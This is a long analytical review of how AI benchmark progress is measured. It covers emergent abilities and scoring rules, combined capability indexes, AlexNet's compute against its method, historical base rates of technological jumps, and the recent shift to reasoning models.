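Errors are rarely independent in practice, so scoring full answers instead of steps does more than change the scale. Two systems could each get 90% of steps right on ten-step questions but finish very different shares of answers. If the first system's errors are spread at random, it finishes about 35% of answers. If the second fails every step of one question in ten and makes no other mistakes, it finishes 90%.

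### Emergent abilities

This problem is central to a dispute about large language models. In 2022 a group of researchers called abilities "emergent" if small models lack them and large ones have them, so that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the small models' results. These jumps appear as models get bigger rather than from one year to the next, but they depend on the scoring rule in the same way.

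Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced many of these jumps to how answers were scored. They used the formula above, with tokens in place of steps. A token is the unit of text a model produces, such as a word, part of a word or a digit. If the chance of getting each token right rises smoothly with model size, the chance of getting a long answer exactly right stays near zero and then rises sharply.

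"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of metric could explain why OpenAI's GPT-3 models had seemed to acquire arithmetic suddenly. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When only exact answers counted, the scores for answers of four or five digits rose sharply at the largest model size. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by the number of tokens that would have to change to make each answer correct, and the improvement became gradual. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models got some answers exactly right, which earlier tests had been too short to detect.

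The pattern extended to BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on it appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model rates the correct option as the most probable. Google's LaMDA models had seemed to jump on some tasks under the second rule. Those jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the tasks with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. Chance may also have produced some of the reported cases, since 220 tasks, 40 scoring rules and 10 model families make nearly 90,000 combinations.

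They also created jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to compress photographs and rebuild them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted the photographs whose error fell below a fixed limit, an ability seemed to appear suddenly.

BLEU is nonlinear in a similar way. If each word has the same independent chance *p* of matching the reference, the four shares that BLEU combines are *p*, *p*², *p*³ and *p*⁴, which gives a score of *p*^2.5. Converting the English-German scores back to *p* reduces the 2016 neural system's lead over the trend only from 2.2 years to 2.0, because the scores all lay between 20 and 25, where the curve is almost straight.

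### When only the full answer is useful

Jason Wei, who helped write the 2022 definition, replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that people often want exact answers. A user who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary.

*Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a blog post by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, illustrates the problem with an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump increases steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Both measurements are correct. Someone who needs the hurdle cleared will see a sudden change, but a coach who measures the height of the jumps can predict it.

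The coach's advantage depends on knowing what to measure. Barak notes that researchers may not know how to break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts until a model has solved it. Wei similarly said in 2023 that he had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could use a smooth score to predict exact-match results. Tianshi Li of Northeastern University told Quanta Magazine, in *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024), that the abilities were still unpredictable in that sense. A smooth curve found afterwards shows that progress was gradual, but not that anyone could have predicted when the ability would appear.

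Some jumps also persist under smoother scores. Wei gives the example of writing out words in a phonetic alphabet, where even the probability that models gave to the correct text changed abruptly with model size. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares models by their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text during training. On two multiple-choice exams (MMLU and C-Eval), accuracy, the probability given to the right option and the Brier score all began to improve only when the loss fell below a certain level.

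Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that some abilities might really appear abruptly, while others only seemed to because of the scoring. The later evidence supports that position. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also reports that smoother scores remove some jumps but not all.

### Combining many benchmarks into one scale

Individual benchmarks soon become too easy, so researchers have tried to join them into a single longer scale. Most of these attempts borrow from item response theory, which test designers use to estimate a person's ability and each question's difficulty together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the idea to whole benchmarks:

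score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how steeply scores rise with capability. The formula produces an S-shaped logistic curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit below the difficulty scores 27%, and a model two units above it scores 88%.

The method can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and a newer one scores 88%, which puts the newer model two units ahead. The newer model scores 27% on a hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is one unit above the model's ability. A third model scores 73% on the hard benchmark, which puts it one unit above that difficulty. The third model is therefore two units ahead of the second and four ahead of the first.

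Ho and colleagues fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The same method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose zero and unit Epoch AI chose for convenience by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. That choice does not affect comparisons between gains, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit does not change which of two temperature rises is larger. But Epoch AI also describes the scale as linear, so that a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150.

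### Does the curve set the intervals?

Lewis objects that the size of each step comes from the assumed curve, and that other curves can fit the same data. Ho and colleagues had tested one alternative, a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. It explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve.

The choice of curve can change which of two gains is larger. On a single benchmark, a rise from 88% to 98% is nearly twice as large as a rise from 27% to 50% on the logistic curve, but less than half as large on the straight line. Combining many benchmarks reduces such differences, because a model near the top of one test is usually in the middle of another. Lewis accepts that changing the curve would mostly alter the gaps between neighbouring models, not the overall pattern.

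Lewis is more concerned that benchmark designers build tests around current models because they want questions that separate today's best systems. If newer benchmarks cover narrower ranges of ability, the same improvement produces a larger rise in score. The fitted slopes should correct for this, but only if every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, which he doubts. He suspects that the effect explains some of the apparent acceleration since 2024.

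Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, also considers it circular to base difficulty on current models or people, and proposes a scale measured in bits. The test asks models to continue a sequence. Its difficulty depends on how much information is needed to describe the pattern and how many steps it takes to work the pattern out. The scale has a real zero and equal units, with each extra bit doubling the estimated effort of searching for the answer. In a first trial with twelve language models, harder items got fewer correct answers. However, equal steps on the scale need not be equal steps in usefulness, and the difficulty estimates depend on which language model calculates them.

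The choice of scale matters even when the unit is a natural one, such as time. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. Ho and colleagues found that a steady gain of 0.55 units a year on their scale corresponds to a time horizon that grows more than sevenfold each year. The same models therefore follow a straight line when plotted on that scale and an exponential curve when plotted by time horizon.

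Lewis compares two successive Claude models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which have time horizons of 293 and 719 minutes. If minutes measure ability, that one update was a bigger advance than all previous AI progress. On a logarithmic scale, it was 1.3 doublings.

### Which claims survive a change of scale?

Rescaling a benchmark's scores doesn't change which system leads or when the lead changed, as long as the scores stay in the same order. On any such rescaling of BLEU, a neural system still passed the English-French record in October 2014. A different measure could change that result, since human judges sometimes preferred translations with lower BLEU scores.

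Such a change of scale also preserves the delays between systems and the periods without a new record. For example, AlphaFold 2's best rivals in 2020 had overtaken the first AlphaFold, so on any such scale they reached its 2018 result in less than one two-year round.

The size of a jump depends on the scale, even when AI Impacts' method expresses it in years, because the method extends a line through the earlier scores and that line changes with the scale. Whether progress accelerates also depends on the scale. For any record that improves every year, some order-preserving scale turns the whole history into a straight line, with no jump or change in slope. Such a scale may be contrived, so it is more useful to check whether several reasonable scales agree. Using the trend from the two earlier contests, AlexNet's jump is less than ten years on all four scales. AlphaFold 2's jump ranges from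 less than one year to almost twelve.

Combined indexes depend more on the choice of scale, because rescaling the individual benchmarks can change even the ranking of models. For example, if one model scores 50% and 98% on two tests and another scores 60% and 95%, the second has the higher average score, but the first has the higher average log odds.

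## Was the leap in the method or in the resources behind it?

AlexNet learned from the same photographs as the engineered systems it beat, but it used far more computing power, by a rough estimate 20 to 100 times as much. Studies of later progress attribute large shares of it to both resources and ideas. Some also find that a new method's advantage grows as more resources are used.

### Gains per year and gains at a fixed budget

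A plot of benchmark records by year shows the combined effect of better methods and greater resources. Suppose an error rate has been falling by 1 point a year while every team trains for a week on one processor. A new system trains on a hundred processors and beats last year's record by 5 points, which puts it four years ahead of the trend. If the old method would have gained 4 points from the extra processors, the new method accounts for only 1 point.

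A forecaster should treat gains from better methods differently from gains from more resources. Larger budgets are often predictable, and the gains from them stop when the money, chips or data run out. A better method can appear without any rise in spending, and competitors can copy it on machines they already own.

Some methods also need a minimum amount of resources before they work. Neural translation did worse than phrase-based translation until both had about 15 million words of training text, so the better method depended on the amount of text.

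### How much computing power did AlexNet use?

Researchers measure training compute in arithmetic operations, such as one addition or one multiplication. A network processes each training image forwards, then works backwards through its layers to adjust the weights, which costs about twice as much again. So:

training operations = operations per image × 3 × passes through the data × number of images

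AlexNet needs about 1.43 billion operations to classify an image, and about three times as many to train on one. Its creators made 90 passes through 1.2 million images, which comes to 4.6 × 10¹⁷ operations. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) uses almost the same figure, 4.7 × 10¹⁷. The total is also close to the 4.5 × 10¹⁷ operations that AlexNet's two graphics cards would perform in five and a half days at 30% of their top speed.

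The table compares this total with some rough estimates for other systems.

| System | Training operations | AlexNet used |
|---|---|---|
| Digit-reading network, 1989 | 6 × 10¹⁰ | 7 million times as many |
| Old trend in record budgets, extended to 2012 | 9 × 10¹⁴ | 500 times |
| Fisher vectors, 65,536 features per image | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 100 times |
| Fisher vectors, eight times as many features | 3 × 10¹⁶ | About 20 times |
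| Newer trend in record budgets, at its start in 2009 | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 8 times |

The 1989 network trained for three days on a workstation, not much less than the five to six days AlexNet took. At that workstation's speed, AlexNet's training would have taken about 60,000 years.

The two trends come from *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), which estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems. Compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. Measured against the old trend for systems that set compute records, AlexNet was about 15 years ahead, although its error rate was only three to six years ahead. Other networks had left the old trend before AlexNet, so its compute was more unusual for ImageNet than for machine learning as a whole. Sevilla and colleagues caution that a few projects using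 very large amounts of compute dominate the trends in record-setting systems.

The Fisher-vector estimates are less certain. *Exploiting Image-trained CNN Architectures for Unconstrained Video Classification* (2015) reports that extracting Fisher vectors and network features took about the same time on an ordinary processor. If the same held for the ImageNet systems, the large difference was in training. AlexNet did the equivalent of 270 forward passes for every image, while a Fisher-vector system extracts its features once. A linear classifier with 65,536 inputs and 1,000 categories has about 66 million weights, slightly more than AlexNet, but each pass takes much less computation. The estimates assume ten passes and could be several times too high or too low.

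### What the photographs and graphics cards made possible

The 2010 ImageNet contest supplied 1.46 million images, 74 times as many as that year's PASCAL VOC. The NEC-led team that won the contest wrote in *Large-Scale Image Classification* that almost no public benchmark of this size had been available to researchers before. The team saw slow feature extraction and classifier training as a main obstacle. Storing Fisher vectors of the size in the table for 1.2 million images would take about 315 gigabytes, far more than a desktop computer of the time could hold in memory.

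Engineered systems could also learn from all these photographs, so AlexNet's win cannot be explained by its rivals being unable to use the data. *Good Practice in Large-Scale Learning for Image Classification* describes how to train linear classifiers on millions of images by updating the weights after each small batch.

Training on graphics cards also predated AlexNet. Sevilla and colleagues date the idea to at least 2005, and find networks as large as AlexNet from the early 2000s. AlexNet's two cards cost about $500 each, so most rival laboratories could have bought them. But a neural network could gain accuracy from another week of computing, whereas a linear classifier on fixed features soon stops improving. In that sense, AlexNet's larger computing budget was partly a consequence of its method.

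Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that reaching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. The 2019 figure is about 10¹⁶ operations, within the range estimated for the Fisher-vector systems, so a 2019 network could probably have matched AlexNet with the compute of an engineered system. With that much compute, AlexNet could have gone through its training images only about twice, and would probably have done badly.

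### A 1989 network with modern training

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 digit-recognition network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained on 7,291 small images. The original images were lost, so he made substitutes from MNIST. His copy misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 in the original paper.

Karpathy then applied modern training techniques to the same small network. A new loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise, slightly raised the number of mistakes to 87. A newer way of adjusting the weights reduced it to 72. Shifting the training images by up to a pixel brought it to 43, and dropout with a simpler activation function brought it to 32. He also tried both the old and the new training with about seven times as many images:

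| Training | 7,291 images | 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 techniques | 82 mistakes | 54 mistakes |
| Modern techniques | 32 mistakes | 24 mistakes |

The credit due to each change depends on which is added first. Adding the techniques first removes 50 mistakes, and adding the data then removes 8 more. In the reverse order, the data remove 28 and the techniques remove 30. Averaging over both orders gives what economists call Shapley values, which credit the techniques with 40 of the 58 mistakes removed, or 69%, and the data with 18.

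Erdil and Besiroglu cite the experiment as an example of a gain without extra compute, but the modern techniques needed almost four times as much training time. Karpathy also checked the test error after each change, so some of the gain may come from choosing techniques that suited the test digits. Still, ideas developed after 1989 clearly helped even a tiny network trained on a tiny dataset.

### Dividing progress after AlexNet

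Erdil and Besiroglu applied the same averaging to progress on ImageNet. They fitted this model to 124 vision systems:

accuracy = s(C) × s(D)

C = a₁ + a₂ × (year − 2012) + a₃ × log(compute)

D = b₁ + b₂ × (year − 2012) + b₃ × log(training images)

Here s is the logistic curve, which keeps each factor between 0 and 1. The year terms stand for better algorithms, which let a system get more from the same compute or data. The table shows how the model divides the improvement between some well-known networks.

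| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | None |
| AlexNet | ViT-H/14 | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-H/14 | 35% | 43% | 21% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Algorithms mattered most in the early years, when ResNet-50 improved greatly on AlexNet with the same training images. Over the whole period, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy about every nine months, although the 95% confidence interval runs from four to 25 months. Hernandez and Brown estimated a halving time of 16 months, partly because they measured the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy, which later systems could reach easily.

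These comparisons start with AlexNet, so they cannot show how much of its lead over Fisher vectors came from the method and how much from resources. The model also assumes that algorithms improve at a constant pace, so it cannot detect a jump. Its year terms also include the effects of anything else that improved over time, including the number of people working on the problem.

### Gains that appear mainly at large scale

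Karpathy also tried a small version of the transformer, a network design from 2017, with about the same size and compute as the 1989 network, and it did worse. Yet transformers became the basis of large language models, which suggests that their advantage depends on scale.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training transformers and LSTMs with about 2 to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy in predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The researchers then removed four improvements made to transformers since 2017. This older-style transformer was less efficient than the modern one, but the gap between them hardly changed with scale.

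All the changes tested, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, together gave a gain of less than ten times at small scale. Extended to 2023 budgets, the same trends imply a gain of about 3,360 times. The switch to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and a better balance between network size and amount of training text accounts for another factor of 3.7.

A method whose advantage grows with budget can produce a slope change without a level shift. When researchers first try it on a small budget, the gain looks modest. As budgets grow each year, its lead widens, and progress speeds up even if nobody invents anything else. If budgets rose suddenly, the same advantage would produce a jump.

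The large figures are extrapolations. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, while the conclusions extend to about 10²³. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap, and Melis and colleagues had already shown how much tuning could help LSTMs. Both kinds of network are learned methods, so the experiment is only an analogy for the change from engineered methods to learned ones.

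The same models can also show rapid progress in algorithms or none, depending on the reference they are measured against. The efficiency of a series of ever-larger transformers of one newer type grows by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

Better data complicate the division further. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newer collections raised efficiency 12-fold and the newer recipes raised it 3.7-fold. Much of the improvement in the data came from better filtering, which is itself a result of research. The gain from data might be smaller in large models, which can absorb more low-quality text. The scores also came from only ten benchmarks, all fairly easy.

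### Did the researchers or the method lower the error?

People are another resource. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* lists 24 teams in 2013, more than in the previous three years combined. Six of them entered only the object detection task, which left 18 in the main contest, three times as many as in 2012.

More teams mean more chances of a very good score. If only six of the 18 teams, chosen at random, had entered, the best error would have averaged 13.0% instead of 11.7%. By this measure, the larger field accounts for 1.3 points of the year's 4.7-point fall in error. The remaining 3.4 points exceed the 2.4-point gain of 2011. Nine of the 18 teams beat AlexNet's winning score, so the improvement did not depend on one exceptional entry.

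Teams that entered in both years provide a better test, because much of their experience and staff stayed the same. The University of Amsterdam used Fisher vectors in 2012 and had switched to a convolutional network by 2013. Its error fell from 29.6% to 14.3%, a relative reduction of 52%. The Tokyo group kept Fisher vectors and reduced its error by only 7%. Two teams are a small sample, and the one that switched could copy a published design. But the number of researchers does not easily explain the contrast, which suggests that most of the gain in 2013 came from the method.

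Extra researchers probably mattered more in later years, once the easy gains from copying AlexNet were gone. They also shared ideas, which the calculation with six random teams leaves out. The 2013 winner, for example, chose its network design with a new technique for visualising what a network had learned.

Compute estimates miss much of this effort. Sevilla and colleagues count only the final training run, because papers often leave out the earlier runs used to choose settings. Software tools also save effort. LeCun (2019) writes in *Deep Learning Hardware* that the available hardware and software have greatly influenced progress in neural networks.

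### Running old methods on new machines

Researchers in other areas of computing have separated the effects of better methods and better hardware by running old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones. Erdil and Besiroglu summarise a 2022 study of programs for linear optimisation (finding the best plan under a set of limits). Over about 20 years, better hardware made these programs about 20 times faster. Better algorithms made them a further nine times faster, or about 50 times for problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers. In computer chess, hardware contributed roughly twice as much as software.

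A similar test for ImageNet would train Fisher vectors and an AlexNet-style network on the same photographs, with equal computing budgets and equally careful tuning, at several levels from about 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁹ operations. If Fisher vectors did better below some budget and worse above it, cheap computing would explain why the jump came in 2012. If the network did better at every level, the method would account for more of the jump.

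*Deep Fisher Kernels* reports significant gains for Fisher vectors from training the Gaussian mixture and the classifier together, instead of fixing the mixture first. In *Deep FisherNet for Object Classification*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2016) trained a convolutional network and a Fisher-vector layer as one system. On PASCAL VOC, it was more accurate and more efficient than either a plain network or standard Fisher vectors, so Fisher vectors were still a useful way to combine features in 2016. But both experiments improved the method by making more of it learned, so they do not show how far hand-designed features could have gone with AlexNet's computing budget.

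## How often do records leap ahead of their trend?

A search through the history of technology found ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at once. On machine-learning benchmarks, about one in fifty new records is a gain roughly ten times the usual size. The two figures measure different things, and neither is the chance of a jump in a given year.

### Ten jumps of more than a century

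AI Impacts (2019) started from about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have leapt ahead of their trend, many of them from personal contacts or from people answering questions on Facebook and Quora. It left out many for lack of relevant data and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology.

They found 88 jumps of at least ten years, which came from 63 events. In 48 of these events, the earlier trend was too short, noisy or uneven for the researchers to call the jump a clear break. Of the other 15, five were worth between ten and a hundred years of earlier progress, including the Eiffel Tower and the Fairey Delta 2. The remaining ten were worth more than a century:

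| Event | Date | Measure | Years of prior progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | About 2650 BC | Tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude of an object | 227 |
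| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of military cargo | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of military cargo | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor | 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Some of these figures depend heavily on the measure or the trend. The 1858 telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But the British warships AI Impacts used for comparison had been growing faster than exponentially, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of their actual growth curve.

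### Why the survey gives no simple frequency

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one clear jump of more than a century's progress. That share is a poor guide to technology in general, because the researchers went looking for jumps. AI Impacts calls its results a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends. Even that bound is uncertain, since the researchers followed some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps.

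The rate also depends on what one counts. Grace (2020), a lead author of the survey, notes that anyone can define any number of similar trends, so a single event can produce several jumps. The average trend had a 0.1% chance per year of a clear jump of more than a century. Pooling the years of all the trends gives only about 0.02%, because a few trends cover thousands of years with little data. On average, such jumps made up 1.4% of a trend's new data points but 14% of its total progress.

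In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. He read briefly about each and judged that 12 (24%) had made a big jump. He guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would leave four, or 8%. He also warned that his own interest in jumps might have made him see too many.

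A researcher from the AI Impacts project replied that the project had examined eight of the 50 technologies and found large, clear jumps in three. That is close to Sempere's assumption of one third, but eight is a very small sample. The researcher also pointed out that some of Sempere's categories, such as robotics, cover many technologies, while others, such as condoms, cover little more than one. A broad category is more likely to contain a jump, so the rate for a single narrow technology could be well below 8%.

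### Which trends jumped

Several of the largest jumps happened when a fast-improving technology crossed a threshold. The first successful aeroplane, in 1903, flew at about 30 miles per hour. At that speed, an Atlantic crossing would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. Planes then improved for 16 years without affecting the transatlantic speed record, because none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles. The first plane to cross non-stop was about four times as fast as the best liner. A missile has to travel at thousands of miles per hour to cross an ocean unpowered, so it too was bound to break the record by a wide margin. Grace suggests that anyone following the speed of rockets could have predicted that jump.

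Other jumps followed a scientific discovery or an unusual decision to spend money, and nuclear weapons depended on both. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high because the German army wanted to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away and was willing to sacrifice accuracy. Similar guns may have been possible for some time before anyone wanted one. In a comment on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, Sempere adds another cause of jumps, cheap physical tricks such as the Bessemer process for making steel.

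Jumps were most common in features that are useful but not the main purpose of a product, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Six trends tracked roughly what a product was for, such as how much cotton a worker could clean in a day. Together, these six had two jumps, neither larger than 100 years. Benchmark scores are arguably more like these six trends, because researchers work directly to raise them. But six trends are a small sample, and Grace leaves open whether direct effort makes jumps less likely.

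Jumps also tended to coincide with changes in the pace of progress. The pace changed sharply at least once in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one sharp change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. Grace describes this link as a quick observation that needs checking.

The survey included only two AI trends, ImageNet and computer chess, and neither had a ten-year jump. Chess ratings rose so smoothly that a program four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stood out.

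### Gains on 435 machine-learning benchmarks

In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) estimated how large the next record on a benchmark is likely to be. They first studied speedrunning, in which players compete to finish a video game as fast as possible, because it offers much longer series of records. They then applied a similar model to 1,552 record improvements on 435 benchmarks, using data from the website Papers with Code in November 2021.

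The model measures each gain as the fall in the log odds of an error, using natural logarithms. For the improvement numbered *t* on a given benchmark:

log(gain) = α + β × log(t) + ε

Here α sets the size of the first gain, β sets how quickly later gains shrink, and ε is random variation. Each benchmark has its own α, but these values are assumed to cluster around a common average, so the model can be fitted to all the benchmarks at once even though most have only a few records.

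The average α was about −1.55 and β was about −0.57, so the typical gain shrinks by a third each time the number of improvements doubles. If the error rate is 25%, a typical first improvement lowers it to about 21%, while a typical tenth improvement, starting from the same 25%, would lower it only to about 24%.

About 95% of individual gains should fall between a seventh of the typical size and seven times that size, because the random term has a standard deviation of about 1. Erdil and Sevilla conclude that at most one in fifty improvements is more than ten times the recent norm, though the fitted spread implies a rate closer to one in sixty. About 2% of the model's predictions were off by a factor of 7.4, which is consistent with the assumed distribution.

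By this model, AlexNet's gain was about four times the typical size for a second improvement, which should happen roughly one time in ten.

At a rate of one in fifty, 1,552 improvements would include about 31 gains of more than ten times the norm. A single benchmark with three or four improvements would have about a 7% chance of having one. Someone following hundreds of benchmarks should therefore expect to see very large gains regularly, even though most of those benchmarks will probably never have one. These gains may also cluster, because a new method such as BERT can improve many benchmarks at about the same time.

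### Short series and missing dates

No benchmark in the data had more than 13 improvements, and the average was under four, which was too few for Erdil and Sevilla to establish how gains shrink. A version of the model in which gains shrink exponentially predicted the final improvement on each benchmark almost as well, with an average error of 17.3% instead of 16.9%. Both versions beat a forecast of no improvement, which had an error of 24.0%, but that is a weak baseline because every case in the test was an improvement.

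The model also uses the order of the records but not their dates, so the once-in-fifty figure doesn't estimate how often a benchmark gets years ahead of its trend. Suppose a benchmark usually gains one unit a year, then has no new record for ten years and gains ten units at once. In the model, this gain is ten times the usual size, but by AI Impacts' formula the jump is zero. If researchers instead made ten ordinary gains in a month, the field would be almost ten years ahead of its trend, but none of those gains would be unusual in the model.

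The model also leaves out changes in slope. Slow progress suddenly became fast in a few of the 25 speedrunning series, but Erdil and Sevilla found too few examples to model these changes. None of the series clearly showed two such breaks.

A simple model of random search at a steady rate cannot make up for the lack of data on how often jumps occur, because it does not match how often records fall. The model treats every attempt at a record as an independent random draw. A record in the top 10% of the distribution takes ten more attempts to beat, on average. The new record will typically be in the top 5%, so the next takes about twenty. At a constant rate of attempts, the waits between records would grow exponentially, by a factor of about 2.7 each time. The actual waits were roughly constant or grew slowly. Either the number of attempts rises very fast or, more plausibly, researchers build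 on earlier attempts.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a broad review of research on advanced AI, also concludes from statistical models of benchmark gains that sudden large improvements are unlikely but possible, though it describes the evidence as highly limited.

### Curves that climb, stall or burst

Other researchers have looked at the shape of whole record curves. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, collected results from 3,765 benchmarks in vision and language, also from Papers with Code. Only about half had results from three or more dates. For the 654 benchmarks with enough records, a program sorted 1,079 curves into three groups by shape:

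| Shape | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early gains, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| Little change, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

Ott and colleagues conclude that progress on individual benchmarks is hard to predict and prone to sudden bursts. But the 22% is not a rate of jumps in AI Impacts' sense, because the program scaled every curve to the same height before comparing shapes. A burst could therefore be a small gain on a benchmark where little else had happened. Some benchmarks also contributed several curves, one for each scoring rule.

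Missing records can also make two small gains look like one large one. From a sample of 365 papers, Ott and colleagues estimated that the website held only about a third of all record-setting results. Erdil and Sevilla used the same website, so missing records could affect their estimates too.

In *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021) used about 2,000 results on 25 benchmarks to examine who sets records. According to Ott and colleagues' summary, most of the jumps came from long-standing collaborations between universities and large technology companies, not from isolated outsiders.

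More recent work focuses on benchmarks that become too easy. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits straight lines and S-shaped curves to the record scores on major benchmarks from 2020 to 2025, and finds that the records rose throughout. This is weak evidence of smooth progress, because a record can never fall and the samples are small.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, judged nearly half of 60 language benchmarks to be saturated, mainly because the scores of the top five models were too close to tell apart reliably. If those scores are near the maximum, the benchmark can no longer show a jump, but if they are low, a new kind of method could still produce one. Recent record curves may therefore flatten even if AI progress has not slowed, although Erdil and Sevilla found no sign of a general slowdown near a ceiling in their data up to 2021.

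### Does competition for records smooth the curve?

Ryan Greenblatt argues in *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* that record curves look smooth partly because researchers stop improving a system once it beats the record. His example is batch normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a convenient range during training. Removing it from later networks would have made them much worse, but the paper that introduced it lowered the record top-5 error on ImageNet only from 4.94% to 4.82%. He thinks its inventors probably had little reason to go further once they held the record. He accepts that some teams beat the record by a wide margin when that is easy, as ResNet's inventors seem to have done.

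Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, offers a related hypothesis about research culture. Benchmarks let researchers settle disputes by comparing scores, and quick feedback encourages them to keep making small improvements. When a benchmark becomes too easy, they replace it with a harder one, and records keep coming steadily. Campolo does not measure how much this smooths progress.

If the argument is right, it affects the two base rates differently. Suppose a new idea could lower an error rate by 3 points, and six teams each use it to beat the last record by half a point. These would count as six ordinary gains in Erdil and Sevilla's model. If all six results appeared within a few months, AI Impacts' method could still detect a jump by comparing the yearly records. That method would miss the jump only if competition spread the gains over years. Teams also have less reason to stop early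 in contests with secret answers, such as the 2012 ImageNet challenge, because they do not know what score they will have to beat.

One reply to Greenblatt's post objects that competition adds points to the curve without preventing jumps, because researchers can spread out the gains from an idea they already have but not from one nobody has discovered. Another reply suggests that the first few innovations in a technology tend to bring larger jumps than later refinements, as they did with aeroplanes. If so, smooth progress in a mature period would be a poor guide to the early years of a new method. Greenblatt warns against assuming that progress would stay smooth if researchers had different incentives, for example if investment in AI were much higher.

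## Is the shift to reasoning models a jump of the same kind?

Since late 2024, most AI records have gone to language models trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. On a broad index of AI ability, the first of these reasoning models was between nine months and two years ahead of the earlier trend, far short of a ten-year jump. The shift had a larger effect on the pace of progress, with the record since rising about twice as fast as before. ImageNet also had a modest jump followed by a change in pace, although the shift to reasoning models replaced one learned method with another.

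### Rewarding answers that a program can check

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a lot of text. To make a reasoning model, they add a large amount of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as maths questions or programming tasks with tests. The model writes out many attempts at each problem, and a program checks the results, so nobody has to mark the individual steps. Training then makes the model more likely to use the kinds of working that led to correct answers.

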